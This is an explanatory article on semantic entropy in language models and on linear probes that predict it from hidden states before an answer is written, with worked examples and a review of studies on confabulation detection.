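# Predicting a language model's semantic entropy from its hidden states before it answers

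## What are semantic entropy, hidden states and credences?

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question many times. It is low when the answers agree, whatever their wording, and high when they make many incompatible claims. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) to tell when a model's answer deserves trust. Later work applied it to confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so rerunning the model with a different random seed may well produce a different answer.

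Measuring semantic entropy is slow because it requires generating several answers (usually ten) to every question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on the numbers inside a model after it had processed the question but before it had produced any output. The classifier predicted better than chance whether the model's answers would differ in meaning. Kossen and colleagues took this as strong evidence that a model's internal states "directly capture the model's uncertainty over semantic meanings". The result can also be interpreted more modestly, and explaining the difference requires some terms from machine learning and one, credence, from philosophy.

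### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each probability is the model's estimate of how likely that token is to come next. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?". The program might draw "David" first, then draw "Fincher" after running the model with "David" added to the sequence.

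Whoever runs the program can tilt the lottery with a setting called temperature, written T. The program divides every logit z by T before applying the softmax:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens and their logits differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, the likelier token has a probability of 0.73. At 0.5 that rises to 0.88, and at 2 it falls to 0.62. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025), while higher temperatures flatten it and lower ones sharpen it. At zero, the program always picks the top token, so the same question gets the same answer every time.

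The variety in a model's answers depends partly on the model and partly on a sampling setting that its operator chooses. Any figure for semantic entropy therefore depends on the setting used.

### Strings and meanings

The probability of a whole answer, considered as a string of tokens, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

p(s | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × p(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

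Here x is the prompt and s is the string. If "David" has a probability of 0.9 and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.95 after "David", the string "David Fincher" has a probability of about 0.86 (leaving aside the token that ends the answer). The product shrinks quickly with length. A string of fifty tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014, so a full sentence can have a tiny probability even when the model's answers would rarely contradict it.

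There is a further reason why string probabilities are a poor guide to doubt. Many strings have the same meaning, and they share out its probability among them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described the problem for multiple-choice questions, where "computer" and "PC" compete for probability although they stand for one concept, and a correct option can lose out as a result. The remedy is to add up. The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it:

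p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over every string s that means c

A set of answers that share a meaning is a semantic class, or semantic cluster.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign changed: H = −Σ p ln p. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when every outcome is equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

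Kuhn and colleagues show how adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning changes the entropy. In their example, a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Two of the strings mean the same thing, so the distribution over meanings is 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is only 0.33 nats. If "It's Paris" were replaced with "Rome" at the same probability, the entropy over strings would stay at 0.94, but the semantic entropy would rise to 0.94 because all three answers would have different meanings.

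### How to compute semantic entropy

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) defines semantic entropy as the entropy of the answer's meaning, and separates this definition from the methods for estimating it. Nobody can compute semantic entropy exactly, because that would require summing over all possible strings, and their number grows exponentially with length. Researchers instead estimate it in three steps.

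To estimate semantic entropy, researchers first sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) draw ten at a temperature of 1 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the fullest statement of the method. They also exclude very unlikely tokens, which makes the answers slightly less varied than if they were drawn from the model's full distribution.

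Next they group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. They use a second language model to check this, and they give it the question along with the answers, because "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". They take the answers one at a time, compare each with one member of every existing group, and start a new group if none matches.

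The last step is the entropy. In the simplest version, known as discrete semantic entropy, the probability of a class is just its share of the sample. If nₖ of the N answers fall into class k, then

SE = −Σₖ (nₖ / N) ln (nₖ / N)

Say that ten answers to the Fight Club question split 6, 3 and 1:

| Meaning of the answer | Count | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Fincher | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
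| Quentin Tarantino | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Sofia Coppola | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. Ten answers with the same meaning would give zero, and ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30, the most that a sample of ten can show. (Readers who go to the original should know that the discrete formula printed by Kossen and colleagues divides by K, the number of classes, instead of N. This is evidently a slip, since their own sentence describes a fraction of the answers. Dividing by K here would give "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 0.33.)

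Ten answers is a small sample, and McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the discrete estimate is on average too low at the usual sample sizes, because some meanings never turn up. In the Paris example, if each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being "London", all ten answers will say Paris about 35 per cent of the time, and the estimate will then be zero when the true figure is 0.33.

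The grouping step also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs against 300 answers they had labelled by hand and found it right 92.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another. Some cases are hard to judge. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes gave a full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the procedure put the two answers in separate classes and flagged a likely confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues, who report the case, think the difference probably did not matter in that context. Semantic entropy therefore depends on who or what judges whether two answers mean the same thing, and for what purpose.

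Semantic entropy also measures only disagreement among a model's sampled answers. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in every answer, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not catch such errors.

### Hidden states and linear probes

None of this requires a look inside the model. A probe does.

A language model passes the prompt through a stack of layers, or blocks, to compute the next-token probabilities. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds an update to the vector at each position, computed from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write it as h⁽ˡ⁾, where l is the layer number. After the last layer, the model multiplies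 the vector at the final position by a matrix to get the logits for the next token.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Each hidden state is a list of 2,048 numbers. The last token of a question has 29 hidden states, one after each layer plus the initial vector, which together contain about 59,000 numbers.

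The pre-answer position is the last token of the input. Its hidden state depends only on the prompt and the model, so all answers sampled for a prompt start from the same state. Changing the temperature affects how much the answers vary but not this state, so a probe that reads it can only learn to predict semantic entropy at the sampling settings used in its training. Many studies also read the hidden state at the end-of-answer position, the last content token of a finished answer, where it can also reflect what the model wrote.

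A linear probe is about the simplest classifier one can put on such a vector. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and squashes the total into a probability. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, writes it as

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b the constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training changes only w and b and leaves the language model alone. With 2,048 weights, a probe can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly by luck, so researchers score it on questions that it has not seen.

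What a probe predicts depends on the labels used to train it. Kale trains correctness probes, which predict whether the model's answer is correct. Kossen and colleagues use the same formula to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low, and their probes are called semantic entropy probes. Training these requires no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

Researchers have a reason to prefer a linear probe: a large classifier might compute the property itself from other information in the hidden state. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, so when it succeeds, the property must already be there in a form that is easy to read off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that high accuracy shows that one can decode a property from the hidden state, but does not by itself show that the model depends on that property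 when it computes its output.

The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a semantic entropy probe, it is the chance that a randomly chosen high-entropy question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-entropy one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives two high-entropy questions scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two low-entropy questions scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a high-entropy question with a low-entropy one, and the probe orders three of them correctly (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four scores would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order. A good AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe's probabilities are accurate.

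Papers in this field use the AUROC to measure both how well a probe predicts semantic entropy and how well semantic entropy, or a probe, predicts wrong answers. For predicting wrong answers, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of models and tasks, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores shared meaning. Grouping answers by meaning therefore helps, but 0.790 is well below a perfect score of 1, and a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would make the same errors about which answers are wrong.

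### Credences

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, which is a claim, true or false, that a declarative sentence expresses. In the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 that it will. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Titelbaum classes credence as a quantitative attitude, which assigns a number to a single proposition, and as a purely representational attitude, which concerns how someone takes the world to be rather than what they hope for or intend.

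Researchers often infer a language model's credences from its answers to a repeated question. In Keeling and Street's example, if a model names David Fincher as the director of Fight Club in 95 of 100 trials, researchers infer that its credence in that answer is about 0.95. If it names him in only 40 trials and Tarantino or Coppola in the others, they infer about 0.4. Keeling and Street doubt that this technique is reliable. Deciding whether models have credences at all requires philosophical argument as well as measurement.

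Semantic entropy already differs from credence in two ways. First, a credence belongs to a particular proposition, whereas semantic entropy is a single number for the whole question. If Fincher and Coppola were swapped in the table above, so that six answers named Coppola and one named Fincher, the entropy would still be 0.90, but anyone who read credences off the counts would ascribe very different ones. Second, semantic entropy describes what the model tends to say, and at least in people, that can differ from what they think likely. A quiz contestant who is 60 per cent sure of Fincher and wants to win will say "Fincher" every time, so their answers would show none of their doubt.

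Liang and colleagues make a related distinction in machine learning. They use "uncertainty" for the dispersion of a model's predictive state and "confidence" for the model's belief that its prediction is correct. Only confidence can be compared with a right answer. A semantic entropy probe aims to estimate uncertainty in this sense, and treating its output as a measure of confidence, or as a credence, takes further argument.

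There is some reason to expect more than a correlation between hidden states and semantic entropy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies when the shares of a model's sampled answers match how often those answers are right. It argues that ordinary training produces this match only if the model in some sense "knows" how likely it is to give an answer that means Paris before it has settled on the wording. If so, the hidden state before the answer should carry that information. The paper notes that the model does not also need to know which answer is correct.

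A probe might also predict semantic entropy by picking up signs in the hidden state that a question is obscure. A person who has never looked inside a language model could make a similar prediction, guessing that its answers will vary more for a question about a minor award in 1968 than for one about the capital of France. The probe outputs a probability that the model's answers will disagree. That probability may come from the model's uncertainty about who directed the film, or from features of the question that tend to go with varied answers. We would expect an AUROC well above 0.5 in either case.

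## How is the probe built, and how well does it predict?

### The forerunner: P(IK)

Two years before semantic entropy probes, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". They added an output to the model that turns the hidden state at the last token of the question into this probability. To get training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and checked them against the answer key. If 20 answers were right, they put the question into the training set 30 times, labeled "I know" 20 times and "I don't know" 10 times. P(IK) therefore estimates the share of the model's answers that will be right.

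They trained P(IK) for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset. On new quiz questions, it had an AUROC of 0.864 for picking out those the model would usually get right. Without further training, it did better on arithmetic (0.928) but much worse on Python programming (0.687), school maths problems (0.624) and guessing the last word of a passage (0.606). When they trained it on all of these tasks except the maths problems, the AUROC rose to 0.752 for maths and 0.853 for last words. Its probabilities were close to the actual shares of right answers on quiz questions, but were often too low on unfamiliar tasks.

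P(IK) also changed when the prompt contained help. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it rose from 18 per cent to 78 per cent when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training questions had come without articles. Extra text alone doesn't explain the rise, because in a similar test on maths problems, P(IK) was higher with correct hints than with misleading ones, and hints taken from other problems lowered it.

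Kadavath and colleagues recognised that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general rather than whether a particular model can answer it. To check, they compared two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, on quiz questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) was slightly higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right (0.46 against 0.41 for one model, and 0.48 against 0.41 for the other).

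P(IK) differs from a semantic entropy probe in two ways. First, Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the new output, so their results do not show that the original model's hidden states already held the information in an easily readable form. Second, P(IK) predicts correctness, which can differ from agreement among answers. In an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite number (one that is neither 1 nor prime) between 1 and 100. If it picks numbers at random, it will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75. But its ten answers would nearly all be different numbers, so its semantic entropy would be close to the maximum.

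### Building a semantic entropy probe

Kossen and colleagues trained only the probe and left the language model unchanged. Their questions came from four public datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles), NQ Open (questions that people typed into Google) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). In most experiments, they prompted Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 to 70 billion parameters) to answer "as briefly as possible" and included five worked examples. These answers averaged about 15 characters. In other experiments, Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B answered in a full sentence of about 100 characters.

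For each question, the researchers had the model write one answer by always taking the most likely token. They saved the hidden states from every layer at the pre-answer and end-of-answer positions. They then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 to measure semantic entropy.

Two filters removed unlikely tokens during this sampling. Top-k kept only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, and top-p kept the most likely tokens until their probabilities added up to 0.9. If "David" has a probability of 0.92 as the first token, top-p drops every alternative and all ten answers start with "David", whereas unfiltered sampling would start with something else 8 per cent of the time. Some questions whose answers would otherwise vary a little therefore count as having no variation.

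Kossen and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to judge entailment, to group the short answers by meaning, and GPT-3.5 to group the sentence-length answers. They then used the discrete formula to compute a semantic entropy between 0 and 2.30 for each question.

Next, they turned these numbers into two labels, high and low. They did this partly because they wanted to detect wrong answers, which is a yes-or-no matter, and partly to make the comparison with correctness probes easier. They chose the threshold γ that makes the two groups as uniform as possible, by minimising the squared distances from each group's average:

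γ* = argmin over γ of [ Σ (Hⱼ − H̄_low)² over questions with Hⱼ < γ + Σ (Hⱼ − H̄_high)² over the rest ]

Here Hⱼ is the semantic entropy of question j, and H̄_low and H̄_high are the averages of the two groups. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.61 and 2.30. A threshold between 0.33 and 0.90 gives a total of 1.03. One between 0.90 and 1.61 gives 0.65, the lowest of any threshold, so the rule labels the first three questions low. The third has the same entropy as the Fight Club question, whose answers split 6, 3 and 1.

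The rule labels a question's entropy "high" relative to the other questions in the dataset. Among four easier questions with entropies of 0, 0, 0.33 and 0.90, it would label the last one high. A simpler rule that puts half of the questions in each group worked almost as well.

The last step is to fit the probe, an ordinary logistic regression. Kossen and colleagues used about 2,000 labelled questions for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length answers. (For Llama-2-70B's sentence-length answers, they left out training questions with middling entropies, which helped a little.) In their summary comparisons, the probe's input was five neighbouring layers. They chose the layers that predicted best within a dataset, which may slightly inflate the within-dataset results. For Llama-2-7B, five layers contain 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers, so the probe had about ten times as many weights as training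 examples. The fitting procedure penalises large weights to limit overfitting.

Once the probe is trained, predicting semantic entropy before the model answers takes a single pass of the prompt through the model. Predicting it from the end-of-answer position also requires the model to write one answer. The hidden state then comes after that particular answer, while the label is based on ten others.

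### Predicting semantic entropy

The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end-of-answer position, depending on the model and dataset. Results were only slightly lower at the pre-answer position, so most of what a probe can detect about semantic entropy is detectable before the model writes anything.

Predictions improved towards the last layers for short answers, but the best layers were more often in the middle for full sentences. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly hold information about the next token, which in a sentence often has more to do with grammar than with the answer's content. In a very short answer, the first token may determine the meaning, so first-token entropy could account for much of the variation in meaning.

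The Llama-2-7B probe's result on BioASQ is one of the highest but deserves the least weight. The probe's AUROC was very high at both positions, even in the early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is probably because BioASQ, unlike the other three datasets, contains many yes/no questions. If the answers to a question are all yes or no, their entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however unsure the model is, while the entropy of answers to an open question can reach 2.30. Llama-2-7B gets only 43 per cent of the BioASQ questions right, so its answers to the open ones probably vary a lot.

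Suppose 40 of 100 questions are yes/no questions with low entropy, and 50 of the other 60 have high entropy. A classifier that only recognised yes/no questions would have an AUROC of 0.90 without any information about the model.

Scoring the probe on the open questions alone would remove this cue. Subtler ones might remain, since a question asking for a continent allows fewer answers than one asking for a person's name. Any probe trained on semantic entropy could learn to estimate how many plausible answers a question has, which would help it on every dataset, not just BioASQ.

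### Predicting wrong answers

Kossen and colleagues developed the probes mainly to detect wrong answers. On this task, the AUROC measures how well the same probe's scores separate wrong answers from right ones, rather than high entropy from low.

The obvious alternative is a correctness probe, which, unlike the semantic entropy probe, learns from an answer key. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the two performed about equally well. Depending on the model, the average difference ranged from 2.8 points (a point is 0.01 of AUROC) in favour of the semantic entropy probe to 2.0 points in favour of the correctness probe.

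They then trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three. This time, the semantic entropy probes did better for every model. With short answers, they led by 10.5 points for Mistral-7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini and 7.7 for Llama-2-7B. With sentence-length answers from Llama-3-70B, they led by 6.2 points. Llama-2-70B was tested with both kinds of answer, and the lead was 7.9 points for one kind and 2.2 for the other. The short-answer comparisons used the end-of-answer position, so they do not show that the probes have the same advantage before the model answers.

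Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, so hidden states may encode it more directly than correctness, which also depends on the outside world and on imperfect answer keys. They support this by noting that semantic entropy was easier to predict than correctness within a dataset. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the form of a question can also make semantic entropy easy to predict, as the yes/no questions show. Second, correctness probes learn cues that work only within one dataset, such as a subject that the model happens to be good at.

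*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect hallucinations (false or unsupported output), includes a "semantic entropy probe" that uses the hidden states from both positions together. The probe learns from labels that mark each answer as correct or hallucinated, so despite its name it is a correctness probe, and its results don't measure how well hidden states predict semantic entropy.

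The probes did not catch errors as well as methods that sample ten extra answers, though they came close on new datasets. Kossen and colleagues compared them with three such methods: semantic entropy itself, an entropy that ignores shared meaning, and p(True), in which the model is given its own sampled answers and asked whether a proposed answer is true. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) later reported TriviaQA scores of 0.745 for a pre-answer probe and 0.826 for full semantic entropy, averaged over four newer models.

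### Putting the answer in the prompt

To test whether the probe tracks semantic entropy or just some feature of the question that correlates with it, Kossen and colleagues kept each question the same but changed the rest of the prompt. TriviaQA supplies a passage for each question that makes the answer easy to find. They normally left these passages out, including from the probe's training data. When they added them for Llama-2-7B, the model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probabilities of high entropy, which were around 0.9 for most questions without passages, also shifted downwards.

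Each question was worded the same in both conditions, so a probe that relied only on the question's topic, or on how many answers the question allows, would have given the same output both times. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this probe did not rely on those cues alone.

The probe may instead have reacted to the presence of a long passage, whatever the passage was about. An irrelevant passage would have been a useful control. Kadavath and colleagues used hints from other maths problems as a similar control for P(IK).

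More importantly, the experiment read the hidden state at the end of the answer, when it can reflect what the model has already written, perhaps by copying words from the passage. The result does not show that the state before the answer reflects the fall in entropy. The closest evidence is the rodeo example, in which Kadavath and colleagues read the last token of the question, but they had retrained the model and were predicting correctness rather than semantic entropy.

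The 26 per cent accuracy without passages is also puzzling, because Kossen and colleagues report elsewhere in their paper that Llama-2-7B answers 64.8 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly without passages. The prompt printed for the passage experiment has no worked examples, while their usual short-answer prompt has five, and this may explain the difference. If it does, the probe was given an unfamiliar kind of prompt in both conditions, and the high entropy without passages was partly due to the prompt rather than the questions.

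### What binary labels discard

Splitting entropy into high and low loses information. Ten identical answers and ten answers split 6, 3 and 1 between three meanings may both count as low. Two questions with almost the same entropy can also get opposite labels if they fall on either side of the threshold, and a single different answer out of ten could have swapped those labels.

Because the labels are binary, the probe estimates the probability that a question's entropy is above the threshold, not the entropy itself. If the threshold is 1.2, questions with entropies of 1.7 and 2.3 could both get an output of 0.99 if their hidden states make them easy to classify. Kossen and colleagues tried softer labels, which rise gradually from 0 to 1 around the threshold, but these did not improve the predictions in early tests.

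Finer labels do help correctness probes. The usual label comes from one answer, which the model writes by always choosing the most likely token. If this answer is right and has a probability of 0.4, and all other answers are wrong, the label is "correct" even though sampled answers will be wrong 60 per cent of the time. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) instead used the share of wrong answers among ten samples as the label. They prove that this share is an unbiased estimate of the model's error rate, and that no other unbiased estimate from the same samples has lower variance.

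They tested the new labels on five models of up to 9 billion parameters. The probe reads the whole prompt before the model answers and learns how much weight to give each token. On SQuAD, the AUROC for predicting errors rose by 0.5 to 4.8 points. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it rose by 0 to 5.4 points. Softer labels may have helped here but not in the earlier tests because a high or low entropy label already summarises ten answers, whereas the usual correctness label depends on only one.

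In the same study, the best pre-answer probe scored between 0.5 and 10.8 points lower on SQuAD than the best method that reads the finished answer, and up to 13.9 points lower on HotpotQA. Miftakhova and Zaytsev suggest that when answers are longer or take more reasoning, more of the uncertainty arises while the model is writing. These figures are for predicting errors, but the suggestion would apply to semantic entropy too. Kossen and colleagues found a small gap between the two positions, perhaps partly because their answers were 15 characters long.

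### Writing code and using tools

Computer programs are a harder test because they are long and two programs that look different can do the same thing. Answers are usually grouped by having a model judge entailment. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), such models tended to put all the programs written for a task into one group, which made the entropy zero whether or not the code was right. Grouping programs by how they behave gave a much wider range of entropy values.

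Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, grouped programs by behaviour in this way and trained probes to predict whether the resulting entropy was high or low. They report the AUROC for three small models at both positions:

| Model | Pre-answer position | End-of-answer position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.62 | 0.88 |

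All six results are better than chance, but neither position is consistently ahead. The differences may be mostly noise. The accuracies that Rakasi and colleagues report for these probes are all multiples of 0.04, which suggests a test set of about 25 problems, and an AUROC measured on so few can easily be off by 0.1. Their probes were also small neural networks that read the last three layers together, rather than linear probes. The results support the claim that one can predict the spread of a model's programs before it writes any, but they don't show that a weighted sum of the hidden state is enough to do so.

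The probes were weak predictors of errors. The correlation between a probe's score and whether the program passed its tests ranged from −0.20 to −0.48, where −1 would be perfect. The correlation was weakest for Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the highest AUROC in the table.

Rakasi and colleagues also used the probes to guide code generation. When the end-of-answer probe gave a high score, the model rewrote the program, up to five times. On 31 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, each of the three models produced one to three fewer correct programs with this method. On 155 harder tasks, the success rate fell for two models and rose for the third. The probe often gave high scores to programs that were already correct, and the rewritten versions were sometimes wrong. The pre-answer probe was used to decide when to switch to a more careful way of choosing tokens. With this method,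 Llama solved one more HumanEval problem, and the other two models each solved one or two fewer. Rewriting programs until they passed their tests helped every model.

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that use tools over several steps. They gave HotpotQA questions to Qwen-1.5B, a small model, which wrote a search query, read the web results and answered. They collected 20 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and trained probes to predict whether the semantic entropy was high. Both linear probes and small neural networks could predict this, and they did better in later layers.

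They also compared ways of passing a warning to another part of the system. A predictor that received only the final answer identified high-entropy questions with an AUROC of 0.618. Adding a written description of the uncertainty raised this to 0.785, and adding information from the hidden state instead raised it to 0.874. The hidden state therefore held information about semantic entropy that was missing from the answer's text.

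HotpotQA labels its questions easy, medium or hard, but these labels barely predicted entropy, which was high for 78 per cent of the easy questions, 82 per cent of the medium ones and 77 per cent of the hard ones. So the probes were not simply recovering the labels. They might still have been detecting how hard a question is for language models, which the labels do not measure.

Shi and colleagues took the hidden states while the model was producing its final answer, after it had received the search results. Their AUROCs therefore don't measure how well a probe would do at the end of the question, before the search. Prediction at that point would probably be harder, because a vague query or poor search results could still change the answer.

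## Why would the state before an answer reveal the spread of answers?

### What the prompt settles in advance

A language model's weights do not change while it answers a question, so the prompt and the sampling settings fix the probability of every possible answer before the model generates the first token. Given a rule for judging which answers mean the same thing, they also fix the semantic entropy. Chance affects only which answers are sampled. Semantic entropy is therefore a function of the prompt, in that each prompt has exactly one value. This would be true even for a model with random weights, so it is not evidence of what the model has learned.

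Two different questions will almost never produce exactly the same 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, so some function from the hidden state to the entropy also exists, but it could be too complicated to learn. For comparison, a whole number determines whether the thousandth decimal of its square root is even. You can't work this out from a weighted sum of the number's digits, and a classifier trained on 2,000 examples would do no better than guessing on new ones.

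A simple function of the hidden state predicts semantic entropy fairly well, which needs explaining. Kossen and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the state's entries to one or two thousand questions, and it ranked new questions by semantic entropy much better than chance.

The result is more surprising because the model needs the state at the pre-answer position only for the first token of the answer. When it computes later tokens, its layers also draw on the states at all the earlier positions in the prompt, so the pre-answer state might contain nothing about the rest of the answer.

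### The first token as a rival explanation

A language model computes its first-token probabilities from the last layer's state at the pre-answer position, so that state determines first-token entropy. In a short answer, the first token often determines the meaning too. After "David", for example, the model will almost always write "Fincher". A probe could therefore predict semantic entropy just by estimating first-token entropy, which doesn't require the state to represent meaning.

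First-token entropy and semantic entropy are different quantities, though, and a standard identity from information theory shows exactly how they differ:

semantic entropy = H(first token) + H(meaning | first token) − H(first token | meaning)

The second term is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains, on average, once the first token is known. The third is the variation in the first token among answers that mean the same thing. When both are zero, the two entropies are equal. In the examples below, the model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5:

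| Two answers | First-token entropy | Meaning still open | Variation in wording | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", "Rome" | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| "San Francisco", "San Diego" | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| "Paris", "It's Paris" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

A probe that read only first-token entropy would predict semantic entropy correctly for the first row and incorrectly for the other two. In the second row, the first token is always "San", but the model is split evenly between two cities. In the third row, the first token varies, but the answer always names the same city.

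Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, found real cases of both kinds. The right answer to one question was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "St" 0.12 and "C" 0.13, all of which can begin an accepted name for the cathedral. The most likely single token, at 0.31, was "Mos", which starts a different answer. First-token entropy counts both the split between "Saint" and "St" and the split between "Saint" and "Mos" as uncertainty.

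For another question, the right answer was Adam Smith and the model wrote "Adam Levine". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct made this kind of error in 610 of its 1,659 wrong answers to short questions. In each of the 610, it had put a probability of at least 0.2 on tokens that could begin the right answer, chose such a token and then went on to something else. The first token left the meaning open in principle in these cases, but the count doesn't measure how often the model was in real doubt at that point. After "Adam", for example, it may have been almost certain to write "Levine".

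Variation in wording matters less in large models trained to follow instructions. Yeom and colleagues studied questions where the model gave the right answer a good deal of probability but began with a wrong one. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 99 per cent of the right answer's probability was on a single first token, compared with 81 per cent in the version without instruction training. Answers that mean the same thing but start differently, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", should therefore be rare in the kind of model most people use, so first-token entropy is a better stand-in for semantic entropy there.

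Even if the deflationary explanation is correct, the probe's success isn't entirely trivial, because entropy is not a weighted sum of the logits. Suppose there are two possible tokens whose logits differ by d. The entropy is 0.69 when d is 0 and 0.37 when d is either 2 or −2. A weighted sum that rises as d goes from −2 to 0 must keep rising as d goes from 0 to 2, so it can't match the entropy. For a linear probe to predict first-token entropy, the hidden state must also contain something that rises and falls with the entropy, whichever tokens are likely.

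### How much does the first token settle?

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy at each token of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Entropy was highest at the first token and dropped sharply afterwards. First-token entropy predicted whether the answer was correct almost as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens was a much worse predictor. Across 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters, first-token entropy predicted correctness with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85.

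When a model had answered a question wrongly, they also supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Among questions whose answers are at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Supplying a random first token lowered accuracy. The first token therefore often decides which answer the model gives, although part of the effect comes from revealing some of the right answer, since one token can be a whole word.

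Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, compared first-token entropy with agreement in meaning. They put 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of factual questions, to three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they had the model write one answer by always taking the likeliest token. They found the first token with any content, skipping punctuation and formatting such as "Answer:", and computed

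first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

where H is the entropy over the 100 likeliest tokens at that position. A model with no preference among the 100 would score 0. One that was split evenly between two tokens would score 0.85.

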